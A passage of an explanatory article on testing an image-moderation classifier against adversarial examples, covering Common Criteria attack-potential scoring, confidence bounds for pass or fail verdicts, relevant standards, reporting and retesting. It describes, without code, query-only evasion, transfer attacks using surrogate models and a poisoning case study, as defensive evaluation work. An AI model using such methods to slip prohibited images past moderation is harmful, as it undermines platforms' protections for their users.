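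But 56 accounts could make the same queries in one day. If the evaluator treats accounts as samples of the product, the window is moderate. The total is then 1 + 3 + 4 = 8, which is Basic. Since the route with the lowest total determines the rating, a low success rate gives little protection here unless new accounts are hard to get.

An attacker who needs one particular photograph published may never succeed, unlike the guesser, who will find the pass number eventually. The photograph may have no adversarial example within the limit, in which case more queries would not help. An average across photographs is a poor guide to this attacker's chances.

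Common Criteria's basic model also leaves out reliance on unlikely chance events, although an evaluator can cite such reliance to justify a different rating. That argument might apply to an attack that works on one photograph in 10,000, but it is a poor one for an attack that works on one in 11.

Other methods estimate risk directly. Yamaguchi and Aoki (2023), in *Attack Tree Analysis for Adversarial Evasion Attacks*, multiply an attack's measured error rate by a number from 0 to 1 for how often attackers are likely to use it. They take the highest result among the available attacks and multiply it by the chance that the attacker completes the ordinary steps, such as getting access to the system. If an attack succeeds on 9% of photographs, the analyst sets its frequency at 0.8, and the attacker has a 50% chance of keeping an account open long enough, the estimated risk is 0.09 × 0.8 × 0.5,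 or 3.6%. The method also reports the fewest queries a black-box attack needs, which can help an operator set a query limit.

The 3.6% is less precise than it looks, because only the 9% comes from an attack test. The frequency is the analyst's judgement, and changing it from 0.8 to 0.4 would halve the risk. Counting only the successes of the best single attack also misses photographs on which only another attack works.

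*RMF* (2024), a framework for measuring machine learning risk, keeps damage separate from effort and doesn't combine the measures of effort. In its case study, an attacker poisons the training data of a road-sign classifier, and *RMF* reports the effort as 21 steps, 1,037 seconds and an amount of computing hardware. *RMF* found no consistent way to turn these into one number. Common Criteria produces one number, but only because evaluators agree to use its point values. A report should therefore give the success rate, the query count and the five ratings alongside the total.

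### The statistical verdict

Suppose a laboratory attacks 1,000 correctly flagged photographs within the claim's limits and changes the classifier's answer on 90. The estimated success rate is 9%, which is below the claimed maximum of 10%. But these photographs are a sample, so the true rate for all such photographs could still be above 10%.

Only a rate above 10% would break the claim, so the laboratory calculates a one-sided 95% upper bound:

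0.09 + 1.645 × √(0.09 × 0.91/1,000) ≈ 0.105

The multiplier is 1.645 instead of the 1.96 used in a two-sided interval, because the whole 5% risk of error is on one side. The upper bound is about 10.5%, or 10.6% with the Wilson method. Both are above 10%, so the test has not demonstrated the claim.

The result does not refute the claim either, because the 95% lower bound is 7.6% and would have to be above 10% to do so. The laboratory can say that its best estimate is 9% and that the data are compatible with true rates both above and below the 10% threshold.

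| Successes in 1,000 | Lower bound | Upper bound | Verdict on "at most 10%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 6.7% | 9.5% | Demonstrated for the attacks in the test |
| 90 | 7.6% | 10.6% | Not demonstrated |
| 110 | 9.5% | 12.7% | Not demonstrated |
| 120 | 10.4% | 13.8% | Refuted |

These are one-sided Wilson bounds. With 1,000 photographs, 84 or fewer successes demonstrate the claim, and 116 or more refute it. A count from 85 to 115 leaves the claim open. This includes 110, even though the estimated success rate of 11% is above the threshold.

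A simpler rule would pass any service whose measured rate is below 10%, including this one at 9%. Under that rule, a service with a true rate of 11% would pass about one time in six. Under the upper-bound rule, it would pass less than 1% of the time. However, a service with a true rate of 9% satisfies the claim but would demonstrate it in only about 27% of such tests under the upper-bound rule. The choice of rule determines whether the buyer or the maker bears most of the risk from chance. The upper-bound rule is the better default because the maker is making the claim, but the security target has to state the rule before the test.

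A larger sample reduces the maker's risk. The number of photographs needed for an 80% chance of demonstrating the claim depends on the true rate.

| True success rate | Photographs needed, approximately |
|---|---|
| 5% | 185 |
| 8% | 1,300 |
| 9% | 5,400 |

At 1,000 queries each, 5,400 photographs could take 5.4 million queries. A maker who expects a rate close to 9% might do better to improve the classifier or claim a maximum of 12%.

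The laboratory must fix the sample size in advance. If it tests 1,000 photographs, misses the target, adds another 1,000 and applies the same rule to all 2,000, a service with a true rate just above 10% gets two chances to pass by luck. The laboratory can avoid this problem by planning both analyses beforehand and using a 97.5% upper bound in each, which keeps the overall risk of a false pass at or below about 5%.

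The middle outcome fits badly into Common Criteria. An attack that changed 90 photographs in 1,000 hasn't broken the requirement, but the evaluator hasn't demonstrated that the attack was unsuccessful either. The security target could define the requirement as met only if the upper bound is at or below the threshold. The service in the example would then not pass, but the evaluator would still report "not demonstrated" so that no reader mistakes the result for proof of a rate above 10%.

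A confidence bound needs random selection, so the methodology's advice that sampling "should not be random" could also mislead an evaluator. That advice concerns evidence such as the developer's own test records, where an evaluator picks items to cover every part of the product. The methodology also says that the sample should represent all the evidence. The laboratory can do this and still sample randomly by dividing the photographs into groups, such as weapons and violence, and drawing at random within each group. If the groups' shares in the sample differ from their shares in real uploads, the laboratory has to weight the results and use a bound designed for weighted samples.

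Under the same guidance, the maker should also not know the exact sample in advance, and ideally someone other than the evaluator should select it. Both rules suit image tests well.

An upper bound applies only to the attacks that the laboratory ran. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, argue that testing every possible transfer attack is infeasible, because an attacker could build adversarial examples on any of a vast number of surrogate models. To cover different kinds of adversarial example with few models, they propose using at least three surrogates, including one whose internal responses closely resemble the target model's and one whose responses differ.

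The proposal gives a laboratory a reason for its choice of surrogates, which is better than taking whichever models are convenient. But measuring the similarity requires the target model's internal responses, so an outside tester can't do it. The paper also doesn't test whether surrogates chosen this way yield more successes than the same number chosen at random.

### What standards say about acceptance

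CEN-CENELEC's draft European standard prEN 18282 has an "Acceptance criteria" section in its chapter on verification and testing. According to its scope, the standard provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure adequately achieves its goal. But the acceptance section shares a page with the sections before and after it, so it is too short to hold detailed thresholds for many kinds of system. The introduction also says that nobody can eliminate every AI-specific risk and that the right level of protection depends on the system's purpose and context. A maker should therefore expect to choose a figure such as 10% and justify it.

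The public comment period for the German edition of CEN-CENELEC's text ended on 15 July 2026.

Presenters at the Common Criteria conference in Rome proposed a protection profile that, according to ICCC, is modular and covers machine learning systems in general. They use vulnerability analysis and traditional penetration testing, with a focus on the AI-specific assets that prEN 18282 defines, and contrast this method with evaluations that try to exploit the model itself.

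This approach fits Common Criteria more easily, because "can an attacker replace the model file?" has a yes-or-no answer. But it may leave a gap, since a query-only attacker doesn't need to steal or alter any asset. There is no mention of an acceptance threshold for adversarial examples in the conference notice. A buyer who sees a certificate based on such a profile should check whether the laboratory attacked the classifier's decisions and, if so, with what query budget.

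Tests for face-recognition spoofing are a closer precedent for judging a system by a rate. The tester shows the camera a fake, such as a printed photograph or a mask, and counts how often the system accepts it. The tester doesn't need the model's weights. ISO/IEC 30107-3 covers these tests, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for sign-in standards, certifies products against it. A certification programme can set a maximum acceptance rate for a pass.

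The precedent supports using a numerical threshold in a test without inside access, but it doesn't justify reusing the same number. A spoofing test can use a fixed set of fakes, while a query-only attacker uses each answer to improve the next image, so a success rate means little without a query budget. The harm also differs, so the rate at which a phone may unlock for a mask can't establish how many prohibited photographs a website can tolerate. An author who cites a spoofing threshold should take it from the edition in force and explain why the comparison is fair.

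### A report that another laboratory could repeat

The report should allow another laboratory to repeat the same test exactly or to run a new one under the same rules. An exact repeat requires the original files, software and random seeds, while a new test requires the sampling method and the decision rule.

| Part of the report | What to record |
|---|---|
| Claim | Version of the security target, the threshold and the decision rule, with the date when the laboratory fixed them |
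| Target model | Version, settings, preprocessing, form of the answer, and the dates of the test |
| Photographs | The source, the selection method, the number in each group, and every exclusion with its reason |
| Attacks | Software versions, settings, seeds, starting images, surrogate models, and any attack that the laboratory tried and abandoned |
| Result for each photograph | Label before and after, size of the change, number of queries, number of flagged queries, and which attack succeeded |
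| Cost | Rule for counting queries, computing time and equipment |
| Verdict | Estimate, bounds, wording of the verdict, and residual vulnerabilities |
| Attack potential | Rating and reason for each of the five factors |

Abandoned attacks belong in the report because they used queries and may show which methods don't work. Leaving them out could also hide that the evaluation exceeded its query budget.

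The laboratory can't publish prohibited photographs, and publishing working adversarial files would help attackers. It can instead store the files securely and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each one, a short code that changes if the file changes. A second laboratory with permission to open the archive can then confirm that it has the right files. The step-by-step attack script should also stay confidential, because publishing it would reduce the expertise and time an attacker needs.

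A second laboratory that draws its own 1,000 photographs will probably count somewhat more or fewer than 90 successes. If the true rate is 9%, the two estimates will differ by at most about 2.5 percentage points in 95% of such pairs. A result of 11% would therefore be compatible with the first, but 15% would suggest that something else differs, such as the version of the service, the mix of photographs or the tuning of the attack.

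### When to test again

A verdict applies to one version of a product and to the attacks known at the time. The CEN-CENELEC draft includes "Life cycle triggers" in its testing requirements, and the maker can specify its own triggers in the security target.

| Change | What the laboratory should do |
|---|---|
| The maker retrains or replaces the classifier | Repeat the whole test on a fresh sample |
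| The service decodes, shrinks or compresses pictures differently | Adapt the attacks to the new steps and repeat the test |
| The service starts returning scores | Add score-based attacks |
| The operator changes rate limits or account rules | Recalculate attack potential; repeat the attacks only if the claim's budget also changes |
| The weights leak, or the maker publishes them | Lower the knowledge rating and reconsider every white-box result |
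| Users start uploading different kinds of photograph | Draw a new sample |
| Researchers publish a stronger attack | Run it on the current version |

After the maker retrains the classifier, the laboratory can start by resubmitting the old adversarial files. If many still work, the old weakness remains. If none do, the laboratory has learned little, because the maker may have trained the classifier on those files or just moved its decision boundary. A query-only attacker would search for new adversarial files, so the laboratory has to search for them too.

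The laboratory can first run a new attack on 200 photographs drawn at random from the original sample, provided the maker hasn't used them for training. If the attack succeeds on 30 or more, the success rate is at least 15% and the lower bound is above 10%, which is enough to refute the claim without a full repeat. If it succeeds on fewer, the laboratory needs to run it on the full sample, because 200 photographs give a wide interval.

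Common Criteria has a similar rule for products assembled from parts that laboratories have already evaluated. The evaluator doesn't have to reinvestigate every weakness that was public before the earlier evaluation, but must reinvestigate one if new technology has significantly reduced the effort to exploit it. DPAttack is a good example of such technology because, with small query budgets, it succeeds far more often than earlier label-only attacks.

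The same rule requires the evaluator to check that earlier assumptions still hold in the assembled product. Suppose a laboratory tested a rented classifier that returned only a one-word label, and a new customer connects it to a website that displays its scores. The classifier hasn't changed, but the earlier verdict doesn't cover attackers who can see those scores.
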